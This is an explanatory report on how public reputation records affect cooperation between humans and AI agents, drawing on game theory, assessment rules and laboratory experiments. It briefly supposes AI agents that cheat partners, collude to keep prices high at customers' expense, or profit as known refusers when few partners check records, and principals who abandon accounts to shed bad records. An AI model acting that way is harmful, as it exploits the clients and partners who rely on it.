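# Public Reputation Systems and Cooperation Between Humans and AI Agents

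## Reputation records and how cooperation is measured

A public reputation system records how agents have behaved and shows the record to those who may deal with them next. Examples include seller ratings on eBay, reviews on Airbnb and client feedback on freelance sites. Such systems matter most between strangers, when one side can cheat or do careless work and the other cannot check beforehand.

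Software now trades in some of the same markets as people. An AI agent is a software system that acts and transacts with some autonomy, today usually built around a large language model (LLM, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce language). It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that others could hold responsible for it. A human or an AI agent cooperates when it accepts a loss or forgoes a gain so that a partner gains more than it gives up. Whether public records lead humans and AI agents to cooperate more or less depends on what the records contain, who reads them and who stands to lose from them.

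### A human translator and an AI agent

Suppose a client needs a technical manual translated into a language she does not read. A human freelancer and an AI agent run by a small company offer to do it for the same price. The site shows her six earlier jobs for each. The human's first two clients complained of errors and the last four were satisfied. The AI agent's first four clients were satisfied and the last two complained. The site computes a score from these reports and shows it next to each name. The AI agent's page also has a badge that reads "AI agent".

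The list of six jobs is a history, the number is a score, and the badge is a label. They carry different information, so a client's choice may depend on which one the client sees. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies reputation among learning agents with a model in which each partner adds a signal between 0 and 1 to an agent's history, and a function turns that history into a score. The site's choice of function can change the scores even when the conduct is the same. If 1 stands for a satisfied client and 0 for a complaint, the human has the history 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the AI agent has 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. With a plain average, both score 0.67. With a moving average that halves a signal's weight for every step back in time, the human scores about 0.94 and the AI agent about 0.23.

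A score can also be a running tally. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), the score rises by one after each act that an observer judges good and falls by one after each act judged bad, within fixed limits. Such a score omits part of the history, usually the order of events and the circumstances of each. For example, it might not show a client that both complaints about an AI agent came after the company replaced the underlying model.

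A label that identifies an agent as an AI gives no information about its past conduct. It would look the same whether the agent had failed all of its jobs or none. A client who sees only the label has to rely on her beliefs about AI agents in general, so an experiment on labels cannot replace an experiment on records of past conduct.

Most of this case already exists. In research on Upwork freelancers described by the UCLA Anderson Review, Siddiq and Zhang sorted the contents of a profile into self-presentation, credentials, price and reputation, which meant clients' ratings of past work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which models a labour market for AI agents, points out that clients on such sites rely on imperfect public signals and that a worker's performance today affects later demand for that worker. A later revision adds that several work sites for AI agents opened in early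 2026. Public registries of AI agents also exist. Some AI agents try to hire people, too. In Semafor's *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, the chief executive described a small volume of agents trying to post jobs for them.

### The four games

Skill, luck, price and honesty all affect real transactions, so researchers mostly study cooperation in games whose payoffs they can set exactly. Four such games appear repeatedly in this research.

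In the donation game, one player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. If c = 1 and b = 3, a donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. A donor who cares only about the payoff of that round refuses, and the pair misses out on a net gain of 2.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If each is a donor to the other, with the same c and b, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators.

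EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes the version of the trust game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995. Both players start with $10. The first mover chooses how much to pass to the second, the experimenter triples that amount, and the second mover decides how much to return. If the first mover passes all $10 and gets $15 back, the first mover finishes with $15 and the second with $25. If the second mover returns nothing, the first mover finishes with nothing and the second with $40.

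In the **public goods game**, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members. For example, four players might start with 10 tokens each, and the experimenter might double the pot. If all four give everything, each ends with 20 tokens. If one gives nothing while the others give everything, that player ends with 25 and the others end with 15 each.

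Lin and colleagues show that the donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma when two players simultaneously choose whether to donate to each other. The reward for mutual cooperation is R = b − c, the temptation to defect is T = b, the payoff of the exploited cooperator is S = −c, and the payoff of mutual defection is P = 0. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S, which holds whenever b > c > 0. Researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With the numbers above, 2R is 4 and T + S is 2.

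The trust game most closely resembles the translation job, where the client commits her money first and the provider then decides how much care to take. It also allows degrees of good conduct, because the second mover can return a little, half or most of the money. Unlike the other games, the public goods game does not let a player withhold her contribution from one member of the group alone, since giving less reduces everyone's payoff. She therefore cannot use a record to treat a free rider differently from the others unless the rules let players punish individuals or choose their groups.

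### Direct and indirect reciprocity

A client who hires a translator again because the last job went well is acting on her own experience. This is direct reciprocity, in which two parties deal with each other repeatedly and each responds to what the other did before. It requires memory and a reasonable chance of meeting again, but no public record.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes indirect reciprocity in two steps: A observes B helping C, and then A helps B. B is rewarded by someone B has not helped. B's motive can be entirely selfish because, as *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) defines the mechanism, helping someone now makes it more likely that somebody else will help B later. A usually cannot watch B in person, so a public reputation system takes the place of A's observation. A then doesn't need to have met B, or even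 to know C.

In most markets, direct and indirect reciprocity operate together, because a client can both read a provider's public record and remember her own dealings with the provider. To measure the record's effect, a researcher has to remove the effect of memory. Theorists can do this by assumption. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) uses an infinite population, so no two players meet twice. Lin and colleagues separate the two in a finite population by having each ordered pair of donor and recipient meet exactly once. When players in an experiment do meet again, some of the cooperation may come from their repeated dealings, so researchers can attribute it to the record only by comparing them with players who also meet again but have no record.

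### Discipline and selection

A reputation record can improve dealings in two ways, which economists who study sellers have long distinguished. In *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) use the example of a company that hires consultants. The company may not know how skilled the consultants are (hidden information), and it may be unable to see how hard they work once hired (hidden action).

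When the problem is hidden information, meaning that clients can't tell which providers are good, a reputation record helps them choose. Clients learn from past results which providers are good and take their business there. This improves their results even if no provider changes its behavior. Suppose that five of ten AI agents always deliver good work and the other five never do. A client who picks at random gets good work half the time, but one who can read accurate histories gets it every time.

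A reputation record disciplines providers when clients cannot observe their actions, a problem known as hidden action. A consultant who could get away with slacking works hard because future clients will hear of it if he does not. The record is useful even when everyone knows the provider's ability. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* analyses this situation, with sellers whose costs and abilities are common knowledge and who choose between high effort and an effort that is worthless to the buyer. The mechanism is designed to get high effort as often as possible.

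This distinction applies to AI agents. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis give the example of a finished film, where reviews help people decide whether to watch it but can no longer change its quality. Similarly, if an AI agent has a fixed model and fixed instructions and does not consider its future earnings, its record can steer clients away but cannot make it work better. A record can discipline an agent only if the agent or its principal responds to future losses. The agent may respond if its training or instructions lead it to weigh later deals against present gains. The principal may respond to falling orders by changing the model, rewriting the instructions or adding a human check.

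These two responses differ in speed. A principal who reviews the figures once a month changes only the next month's conduct, so every client served between reviews gets the old behaviour. An agent that adapts on its own could respond sooner, but it must first link its actions to effects that pass through several other parties. In the chain Lin and colleagues describe, the agent acts, its partner reports on the act, the report enters the history, and a different partner reads the history and decides how to treat the agent. Only then does the agent's own payoff change in response. The agent therefore gives something up as soon as it helps, but benefits later and through a different partner.

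According to Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, the force of reputation depends on four conditions: how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how fast they learn, how much the seller values future business, and how strongly demand reacts to reputation. An agent with no stake in its future, run by an inattentive principal, does not meet the third condition, but the other three can still hold and selection can still work.

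Average quality can rise through selection, when worse sellers leave the market, or through discipline, when the remaining sellers behave better. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, examined the two separately after a change in the rating system. A study of AI agents needs to do the same, because the practical advice differs. If selection causes the improvement, clients need accurate records and a choice of partners. If discipline causes it, someone who can change the agent's behaviour must also bear the loss when it behaves badly.

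### What it means to improve or degrade cooperation

The obvious measure of cooperation is the share of opportunities to cooperate in which participants did so. In a mixed population, it helps to break this share down by who is helping whom, since humans may help AI agents more often than AI agents help humans, and an average over everyone would hide the difference.

A second measure is total gains, the sum of what all participants win and lose. A large favour therefore counts for more than a small one, and a deal that never happens counts for nothing. The sum should include outsiders affected by the deals, because two AI agents may cooperate well by keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

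The division of gains between humans and AI agents is a separate measure. An AI agent's earnings normally go to its principal, so this measure in effect compares the people who deal with AI agents with the people who own them. Last, a record can leave out some participants altogether, such as those with no history yet.

Some experimental markets already report several such figures. *Diagon* (2026) is a test environment where AI agents receive tasks from principals and must hire one another to do them. Its measures include the share of completed tasks that pass a quality test, the inequality of final wealth and the concentration of contracts. It uses the Gini coefficient for the last two, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 as one party gets everything.

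The measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a platform has ten humans and ten AI agents and can arrange 100 encounters a month, each a donation game with c = 1 and b = 3. Without a record, all 100 take place. Under record A, participants can turn down a match, and they refuse anyone without a history. This shuts out two humans and two AI agents and halves the number of encounters. Under record B, nobody turns down a match, but human donors, reassured by good scores, help AI agents in ten encounters where they used to refuse. The AI agents do not change their behavior.

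| | No record | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters that take place | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Times humans help / receive help | 40 / 30 | 20 / 25 | 50 / 30 |
| Times AI agents help / receive help | 20 / 30 | 25 / 20 | 20 / 40 |
| Share of cooperative acts | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Total gains | 120 | 90 | 140 |
| Gains of humans | 50 | 55 | 40 |
| Gains of AI agents | 70 | 35 | 100 |
| Participants left out | 0 | 4 | 0 |

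Each group's gains are three times the help it receives, minus the help it gives. Record A raises the share of cooperative acts from 60% to 90% but lowers total gains by a quarter. The 90% counts only encounters that took place. If the 50 that didn't take place count as failures to cooperate, the share is 45%. Humans' total gains rise from 50 to 55, but eight humans now share the whole sum and the two newcomers get nothing.

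Record B looks better on the first two measures and leaves nobody out. Yet the humans are ten units worse off than with no record, because they spent that much on extra help for the AI agents, whose principals gain the thirty units that help was worth.

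## How a visible record can make strangers cooperate

Under record B, the AI agents received more help and kept refusing as often as before. A selfish agent in their position starts to help only if it would lose more later by refusing than it saves now. That loss depends on how often refusals appear in the record, how much the agent can still gain from future partners, and how many of those partners act on what they read.

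### The price of a refusal

Suppose the members of a large group play the donation game with new partners every round. In each round a member gives once, at a cost c, and receives once, for a benefit b, so a member in good standing gains b − c per round. A member who refuses to give saves c, but with probability q the refusal enters the public record and nobody helps that member again. Otherwise nobody finds out. Members value a gain in the next round at a fraction d of the same gain now, either because they are impatient or because they have only a probability d of still being in the group.

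Good standing is worth d(b − c) in the next round, d²(b − c) in the round after that, and so on. These amounts add up to d/(1 − d) × (b − c). A refusal puts the whole sum at risk with probability q, so helping pays if

q × d/(1 − d) × (b − c) ≥ c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a member gains 2 per round in good standing and saves 1 by refusing to help. At d = 0.5, the future is worth one more round, or 2, so at least half of all refusals must reach the record to make helping worthwhile. At d = 0.9, the future is worth nine more rounds, or 18, so only one refusal in 18, about 6%, must reach the record. If d is below one third, helping is not worthwhile even if every refusal is recorded. The same condition applies to a member who plans to refuse every round until a refusal is recorded, so persistent cheating is no more attractive than a single refusal.

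The assumption that nobody helps an exposed member is strong. Suppose only a share p of partners read the record and act on it. An exposed member gives nothing and still receives help from the rest, worth (1 − p)b per round on average. She then earns pb − c less per round than a member who always helps, instead of b − c less. With b = 3 and c = 1, the gap is zero when a third of partners act on the record. If fewer do, the exposed member earns more than the member who always helps.

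| Discount factor d | Value of the future, in rounds | Refusals that must reach the record if all partners act on it | The same if half of partners act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | no share is enough |
| 0.75 | 3 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.5% | 2% |

### Punishment by third parties

The calculation assumes that members will shun someone who never harmed them personally. Economists call this community enforcement, and much of the theory concerns what members must know about each other for it to work.

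Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even when each member knows only her own experience. Anyone who meets a defector starts to defect too, as do her later partners, until cooperation collapses throughout the group. The threat of this contagion deters members from defecting, because the collapse would eventually reach them too.

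This threat is fragile. In *Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kamei and Nesterov (2020) calculated when it works in groups of eight. If players could choose only between the contagious strategy and constant defection, a 57% chance of another round would be enough to keep them cooperating. But if they can choose any strategy and the chance of another round is above 84%, the threat may not be credible, because a player who has just met a defector may do better to keep cooperating and slow the collapse. In a very large population, the collapse also takes too long to reach the person who started it to deter them.

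In Kandori's other main result, each member has a mark of good or bad standing that changes by a fixed rule. With such marks, patient members can sustain any outcome that benefits them all. Economists call this type of result a folk theorem. *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) describes a laboratory version by Stahl in which every player had a colour. A green player turned purple after defecting on another green player but stayed green after defecting on a purple one. Cooperation rose, but the colour depended on the partner's standing as well as the player's own act, and many real records do not include the partner's standing.

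In *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, Takahashi (2010) shows that players can cooperate even when they see only what their current partner did in the past. They do so in an equilibrium where every player is always exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. For example, suppose everyone in the donation game always helps a partner who gave last time, and has a 0.63 probability of helping one who refused. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, giving costs 1 now and raises the chance of getting help next round by 0.37, which is worth 0.9 × 0.37 × 3, or about 1. The expected benefit offsets the cost, so players do equally well whether they give or refuse.

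Takahashi's equilibrium withstands errors in acting and in recording, but Awaya (2014) notes in *Community enforcement with observation costs* that it fails if looking up a partner's past has even a tiny cost. Players in this equilibrium are indifferent between helping and refusing, so they have no reason to pay for information about whom to help. Awaya restores cooperation by letting players also send each other free messages.

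*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) shows a different weakness in contagion and in the equilibria based on indifference. Both break down when a small share of agents are "committed", meaning they follow a fixed behaviour whether or not it pays. In the model, each player sees a random sample of the partner's past acts before playing a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. Defecting therefore gains a player g if the partner cooperates and l if the partner defects.

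If g is larger than l, constant defection is the only stable outcome, however many past acts players can see. Punishment requires players to have more to gain from defecting against partners who have often defected, and who will probably defect again. When g exceeds l, they instead gain most from defecting against likely cooperators. If l is larger than g and players see at least two past acts, they can sustain cooperation. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more, and some players also defect after seeing one.

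### Why a bare list of acts can fail

The donation game is on the border between these two cases, because giving lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the partner does. With b = 3 and c = 1, both g and l are 0.5. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that if records contain only a player's own acts and g is at least as large as l, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone to always defect. In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates does worse, so it doesn't depend on the indifference that Takahashi's result requires.

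When a member meets a known refuser, refusing to help him saves her 1, as it would with any other partner. Her own list then shows a refusal, and future readers cannot tell that it was a justified punishment. With d = 0.9 and a perfect record, she would risk 18 to save 1. She therefore helps him, as does everyone else in her position, and he loses nothing by having refused. If known refusers get the same help as everyone else, nobody has a reason to keep a good record.

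The difficulty eases if a player gives up more by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. In the game that Kamei and colleagues used, a player earns 5 more points by defecting than by cooperating if her partner cooperates, and 10 more if her partner defects. If she loses between 5 and 10 points in later rounds for each recorded defection, she does best to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors, even though a defection looks the same on her list against either type of partner.

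In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) study a record for games of this kind that only counts defections. Players cooperate with each other as long as both players' counts are below a limit K. Once a player's count reaches K, she and all her partners defect whenever they meet. The system sometimes records a cooperative act as a defection, so the limit has to allow for errors. If K is too low, errors gradually push most honest players to the limit. If it is too high, players with clean records can cheat many times without consequences.

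Such strategies can sustain some cooperation if g is less than l/(1 + l). With long lives and little noise, the share of cooperators can reach at most l/(1 + l). In the game with gains of 5 and 10 points, g is 1/3 and l is 2/3, so the condition holds, but at most 40% of the population can be cooperators. In their work on record-keeping, Clark and colleagues find that more complicated strategies can bring nearly everyone to cooperate in this game. However, these strategies are less stable when the population starts from a different mix of records.

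Designers can also make the record show what each player's partner did in the same encounter, so that readers can distinguish a defection against a cooperator from one against a defector. Clark and colleagues show that this is enough to support cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma if players are long-lived and there is little noise. They compare eBay, where a buyer rates a seller without knowing how the seller's earlier partners behaved, with Airbnb, where users can also look up the feedback a partner left for others. The system still needs an assessment rule that defines which refusals to cooperate count as justified.

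Heller and Mohlin find that when the population includes committed agents and players see only a sample of past encounters, showing both players' acts supports cooperation only if g is less than (l + 1)/2. In a donation game, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. But if the record leaves out everything a player did to partners who defected, cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma, because punishing a defector can no longer damage the punisher's record.

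Letting either player cancel the encounter also helps. Cancelling leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation but protects the canceller from exploitation. Cancelling on an honest partner is unprofitable, so the record doesn't need to penalise it and can count only defections. Players can then avoid known defectors without damaging their own records, and Clark and colleagues show that a list of each player's own acts is enough to sustain cooperation. For example, a client who declines to hire a translator with bad reviews punishes him without cheating him, and nobody will mistake her decision for cheating.

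### What people do when others can see their record

Experiments with people test parts of this theory, though usually in small groups over a couple of hours. *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (Capraro, Giardini and colleagues, 2016) examines whether people behave better simply because someone will rate them. Online workers each received ten cents, which they could keep or give to a partner, who would get double. The ratings ran from one to five stars and were opaque, meaning that readers saw the stars but not what had earned them.

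The 95 participants who knew that their partner would see and rate their choice cooperated about as often as the 96 whom nobody rated. Another 96 heard that the researchers would use the ratings to choose people for a well-paid task later, and this made no significant difference either.

Participants in a further study played the game twice. Before the second game, they learned that someone would rate their choice and that another participant would then choose a partner from five people with different ratings. In one version, cooperation among the 104 participants rose from 53% to 69%. Of the 49 who defected in the first game, 20 cooperated in the second, while only three of the 55 cooperators switched to defection. In the other version, participants also chose a partner by star rating before the first game. In that version, 16 of 53 defectors switched to cooperation and no cooperator switched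 to defection.

The results fit the inequality, since a player risks nothing when a rating affects no future encounter. But some of the increase may come from playing a second time, because no comparison group played two games without ratings. The promised round with a chosen partner was fictitious. Capraro and colleagues argue that participants who suspected this would have responded less, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one.

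Participants cooperated much less with partners who had a one-star rating, but they cooperated no more with three- or five-star partners than with unrated ones. Ratings also depended on who gave them. Defectors received an average of 1.48 stars from cooperators and 2.80 from other defectors.

A record may also reward conduct that has little to do with what its reader wants to know. *Trust and trustworthiness reputations in an investment game* (Charness, Du and Yang, 2011) tested this with 160 students in Shanghai, who played 36 rounds of a simplified trust game in groups of ten, switching between its two roles. The first mover decided whether to trust the second, who then either returned part of the gain or kept it. Some first movers could see how often the second mover had returned money. Others could see only how often the second mover had trusted someone when playing the first role. A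 baseline group saw neither record.

| | First movers who trusted | Second movers who returned money when trusted | Pairs with both trust and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 24% | 24% | 6% |
| Record of returning | 54% | 66% | 36% |
| Record of trusting | 54% | 28% | 15% |

Both records more than doubled trust, but only the record of returning made second movers return much more. When the record showed only trusting, second movers could keep the money without harming their record, and most did. Trust alone determines the total gains in this game, so the two records raised total gains equally, but players split those gains very differently.

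Trusting lost money on average in a single encounter, because in every treatment fewer than seven in nine second movers returned money, the share needed to break even. But when others could see a record of trusting, the students who trusted more often earned more overall, because later partners trusted them in turn. This indirect reciprocity made trusting an investment, whose value should shrink as the last round approaches. Trust did fall over time, as did the share of second movers who returned money.

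First movers looked at the available history about 70% of the time. If the history had no effect on their other decisions, p in the earlier calculation would be 0.7. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, about 10% of refusals would then have to reach the record, instead of 6%.

The researchers supplied the record in these experiments, but on most platforms someone has to make the effort to report. Kamei and Nesterov studied such reporting with 360 students at the University of York. Groups of eight played a prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and each round had a 95% chance of being followed by another. In four of the five treatments, players could report what their partner had done after each round, and the software allowed only true reports. Reporting was either free or cost one point, worth about two-thirds of a penny. The report went either to the partner's next partner only or into a record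 that all the partner's later partners could read.

When reporting was free, players reported 72% of acts if reports went only to the next partner and 78% if they stayed on a lasting record. A tiny fee of one point per report cut these shares to 21% and 28%. Without reports, players cooperated 35% of the time. Free reports raised this to 50% when they went only to the next partner and to 58% when they stayed on record. With the fee, reports that went only to the next partner had no significant effect on cooperation, but the lasting record still improved it significantly. The record's effect emerged mainly in the second half of the sessions, after players had learned to use it.

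The inequality helps explain the difference. In this game, a player who cooperates gives up 5 points and the partner gains 20. If a report reaches only the next partner, a player who defects once can lose at most 20 points in the next round. With a 95% chance of a next round, defecting is unprofitable only if partners report at least 5/(0.95 × 20), about 26%, of defections. Players who had to pay to report did so for 21% of acts, and those who could report for free did so for 72%. If the report stays in a lasting record, the defector can lose help in many later rounds, so far fewer reports may be enough. This calculation is rough because it assumes that partners always punish a reported defection and otherwise always cooperate.

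Records do not always help, however. Kamei and colleagues later had 192 students in Osaka play in groups of four, some of whom could see their partner's last five acts. Cooperation was 52% without this information and 51% with it. When students could also see what their partner's earlier partners had done, cooperation was 58%, which was not a significant increase. The researchers estimated that more than 15% of players in every treatment always defected. They suggested that the positive effects in earlier experiments may have come from something other than the information itself, such as the act of reporting or the display of players' identities.

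Theory predicts the opposite pattern. In the Osaka game, defecting gains 5 or 10 points depending on what the partner does, and a bare list can support strict cooperation in games of this kind. In the York game, defecting gains 5 points whatever the partner does, which puts it on the same border as the donation game, yet the record worked there. One explanation is that players in groups of four meet the same person again in a third of rounds and can rely on their own experience. In Osaka, an estimated 61% of players without records used tit-for-tat, copying what their last partner had done, which may have left little for the record to add. But group size cannot explain everything, since Kamei and Nesterov cite two earlier experiments with groups of four in which cooperation without records was 59.5% and 33.4%.

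### Which assumptions an AI agent may not meet

The people in these experiments kept one identity for the whole game, earned the points themselves and lost money when others stopped cooperating, but any of these conditions might not hold for an AI agent.

The inequality assumes that a bad record follows whoever earned it. An AI agent's identity is usually an account that its principal controls. The principal can replace the model behind the account. This does not by itself remove the incentive to cooperate, because the principal still bears the loss from a bad record, but the new model inherits a record it did not earn, and readers may punish or trust it for what its predecessor did. The principal can perhaps also abandon the account and open another, in which case a bad record can do the principal no more harm than starting over would. If many copies of an agent work under one account, one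 copy that cheats also damages the prospects of the others.

An agent that ignores later deals has d = 0, so any discipline has to come from an attentive principal, whose d may be close to 1. A company whose agent completes hundreds of deals a day hardly discounts the next one. At d = 0.999, b = 3 and c = 1, recording one refusal in 2,000 would be enough to discipline it. Records might therefore discipline such a company more strongly than a human freelancer who takes two jobs a month. The incentive to cooperate weakens if the company knows when it will shut the service down, much as cooperation fell among the Shanghai students as their last round approached.

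Some AI agents lose little when partners refuse to deal with them. In the donation game, all members need help from the others. An AI agent that sells translations loses fees when clients avoid it, but the loss is small if it has more orders than it can handle. It might also find customers on another site that does not show the record. In the earlier calculation, p is then low, and with b = 3 and c = 1, the agent does better as a known refuser once fewer than a third of its possible partners act on the record.

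People in these games also don't decide only by calculating their own gain. About half of Capraro's participants gave away their ten cents in the first game, when no rating was at stake, so the record was affecting a group in which many already cooperated. Developers may have trained an AI agent to cooperate without any reward, or its principal may have told it to maximise profit, so experiments with students cannot show how willing an AI agent would be to cooperate without a record.

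AI agents may meet some conditions more easily than people. Software can log every deal automatically, which would avoid the drop in reporting that Kamei and Nesterov found when each report cost a point. It can also check a partner's record before every deal, whereas the Shanghai students did not look 30% of the time. Both would make a refusal more likely to have consequences.

An AI agent that does not respond to those consequences is a committed agent in Heller and Mohlin's sense. Their results allow for only a small share of such agents, but the share could be large in a market with many AI agents. If these agents often cheat, people have good reason to refuse to cooperate with them. A record that lists only acts does not distinguish these refusals from cheating, so people who regularly meet such agents could get worse records than others.

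## How actions are judged and turned into reputations

Suppose A refuses to help B, who has a bad record. She may be punishing him for cheating, or she may just want to keep her money. A list of acts does not distinguish these motives, so A's reputation then depends on the assessment rule, which determines how an observed act changes the actor's reputation.

### Four verdicts on one refusal

Most models of assessment rules use the donation game and give each player a score of either good or bad. The simplest rule is image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund introduced in 1998. Helping makes a donor good and refusing makes her bad, whoever the recipient is. Other rules also take the recipient's reputation into account. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) compares four rules that all judge helping a good recipient as good and refusing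 one as bad, and differ only when the recipient is bad.

| Assessment rule | Donor who helps a bad recipient | Donor who refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

If A refuses to help B, who has a bad reputation, A keeps her good reputation under simple standing and stern judging. Helping B would also keep her reputation good under simple standing, but would make it bad under stern judging. Under shunning, meeting B gives her a bad reputation whether or not she helps.

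Image scoring needs the least information, and it can support cooperation when q > c/b, where q is the chance that a partner knows a player's reputation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), Geng, Chen and colleagues derive a similar condition, d × q > c/b, for agents that learn by trial and error and value the next round at a fraction d of the present one. A player who refuses a good partner saves c now. In the next round, a partner who knows her reputation refuses her, so she loses b, while a partner who doesn't know it treats her as good. Her good reputation returns once she helps somebody again, so the refusal saves her c and loses her d × q × b on average. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, helping is the better choice if more than 37% of partners know her reputation. The earlier incentive inequality gave a lower figure because an exposed member there lost all future help,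 not just one round of it.

In this calculation, agents automatically refuse bad partners and learn only whether to help good ones. If they can choose in both cases, image scoring has the same problem as a bare list of acts. A loses as much by refusing B as by refusing a good partner. If q is 0.8, she would give up 2.16 to save 1. So whenever helping good partners benefits a player, helping bad ones does too, and selfish players stop punishing. Lin and colleagues note that earlier theorists had already found image scoring to be evolutionarily unstable, meaning that other behaviour can spread through a population that relies on it.

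### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for rules that avoid this problem. They allowed a judgment to depend on what the donor did, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own reputation. Each of these has two possible values, which makes eight situations. Since a rule can assign the donor a good or bad reputation in each situation, there are 256 possible rules. Eight of them, which theorists now call the leading eight, sustain cooperation particularly well.

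The leading eight rules agree on how to judge five of the eight situations. Helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad, whatever the donor's own reputation, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The other three situations all involve a bad recipient: a good donor helps, a bad donor helps, or a bad donor refuses. Each of these can be judged good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Simple standing and stern judging are among them, but image scoring and shunning are not, because both penalise a good donor for refusing a bad recipient. The five fixed judgments also let someone with a bad reputation become good again by helping someone in good standing.

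Geng and colleagues find that learning agents can sustain cooperation under all eight rules if everyone's reputation is known and d > c/b. In their simulations, agents that began by always defecting could learn the cooperative behaviour that goes with each rule.

Not every learning method manages this. Lin and colleagues placed a single learning agent in populations that used graded versions of simple standing and stern judging. Whenever the task required the agent to treat partners differently, four existing methods learned to treat everyone the same. Their own method, which works out how an act will change later partners' decisions, reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. A sound rule may therefore fail to make an AI agent cooperate if the agent cannot connect its refusals with what happens to it several encounters later.

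Groups need a stricter rule than pairs do. In a public goods game, a player cannot withhold a contribution from one member alone, so punishing a bad member also hurts the innocent ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), by Wei, Wang and colleagues, examines groups of three and identifies 128 rules that kept cooperation stable even when the common pot grew by only 10% before the players divided it. Under all of them, a good player should contribute when both others are good and hold back when exactly one is bad. Waiting until both are bad would give free riders too much time to spread.

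### When observers disagree

So far, everyone has agreed that B is bad. Suppose instead that each observer keeps a private opinion, and that A saw B cheat but one observer did not. When A refuses to help B, that observer still considers B good, so he marks A down. Later he refuses to help A, and people who still think well of her mark him down. Pires and Santos call this the punishment dilemma. Justified refusals look like cheating to anyone who thinks the recipient is good, and so lead to further refusals.

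Under stern judging, a few mistaken opinions can multiply quickly. Suppose that all players help those they consider good and refuse the rest, that a share g of opinions are good, and that people form their opinions independently. When A decides whether to help B, an observer approves of A's choice only if the observer and A agree about B, which happens with probability g² + (1 − g)². If 99% of opinions are good at first, the share falls to 98% after everyone has been judged once more, then to 96%, 93%, 86%, 76%, 64%, 54% and finally 50%, even if nobody makes another mistake. At that point, a reputation is no more informative than a coin toss, and players refuse half of all requests for help.

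Simple standing does better in the same calculation, because an observer disapproves only when A refuses someone he considers good. Even if 1% of new judgments are wrong in every round, about 91% of opinions remain good. This figure assumes that no players are constant defectors. In a population of constant defectors, an observer approves of a refusal whenever he thinks the recipient is bad. Half of the defectors then look good at any time, so a player who tries to help only good partners often helps defectors.

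Pires and Santos studied the problem in a model with 100 players who could always help, always refuse, or help only those they considered good. Players tended to copy others who earned more, and 1% of judgments were wrong and 1% of attempts to help failed. With private opinions, cooperation stayed close to zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, even when help gave the recipient much more than it took from the donor. Image scoring did best, but cooperation stayed below 65%. It is less vulnerable to disagreement because an observer doesn't need an opinion about the recipient to judge the donor.

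The strongest theoretical argument for a single public record is that it keeps the effects of a mistaken rating from spreading. Suppose A refuses to cooperate with B. If A and all observers read the same rating of B, they agree on whether the refusal was justified, even if the rating is wrong. The mistake harms B, but it does not damage the reputation of A or of those who later refuse A.

### When the public judge is wrong

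However, a mistaken public rating harms B more than a mistaken private opinion, because he can lose everyone's help, not just one person's, until he repairs the rating. In Wei and colleagues' model, a randomly chosen observer judges each player, and the whole population adopts the verdict. When players meet in pairs, the system recovers from any number of bad ratings, because observers occasionally rate a bad player as good by mistake, and others can then regain their own good standing by helping that player.

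Groups of three may not recover, because 12 of the 128 successful rules have a second stable state in which almost everyone is bad. These rules make it hard or impossible for bad players to redeem themselves unless they meet good ones, which rarely happens once good players are scarce. The population collapses into this state if the share of good players falls below a tipping point. In the example studied, observers wrongly gave bad ratings 5% of the time and wrongly gave good ones only 0.01% of the time. The second stable state disappeared when false bad ratings were not much more common than false good ones. A public judge who errs on the side of leniency lets some cheats through but makes this collapse less likely.

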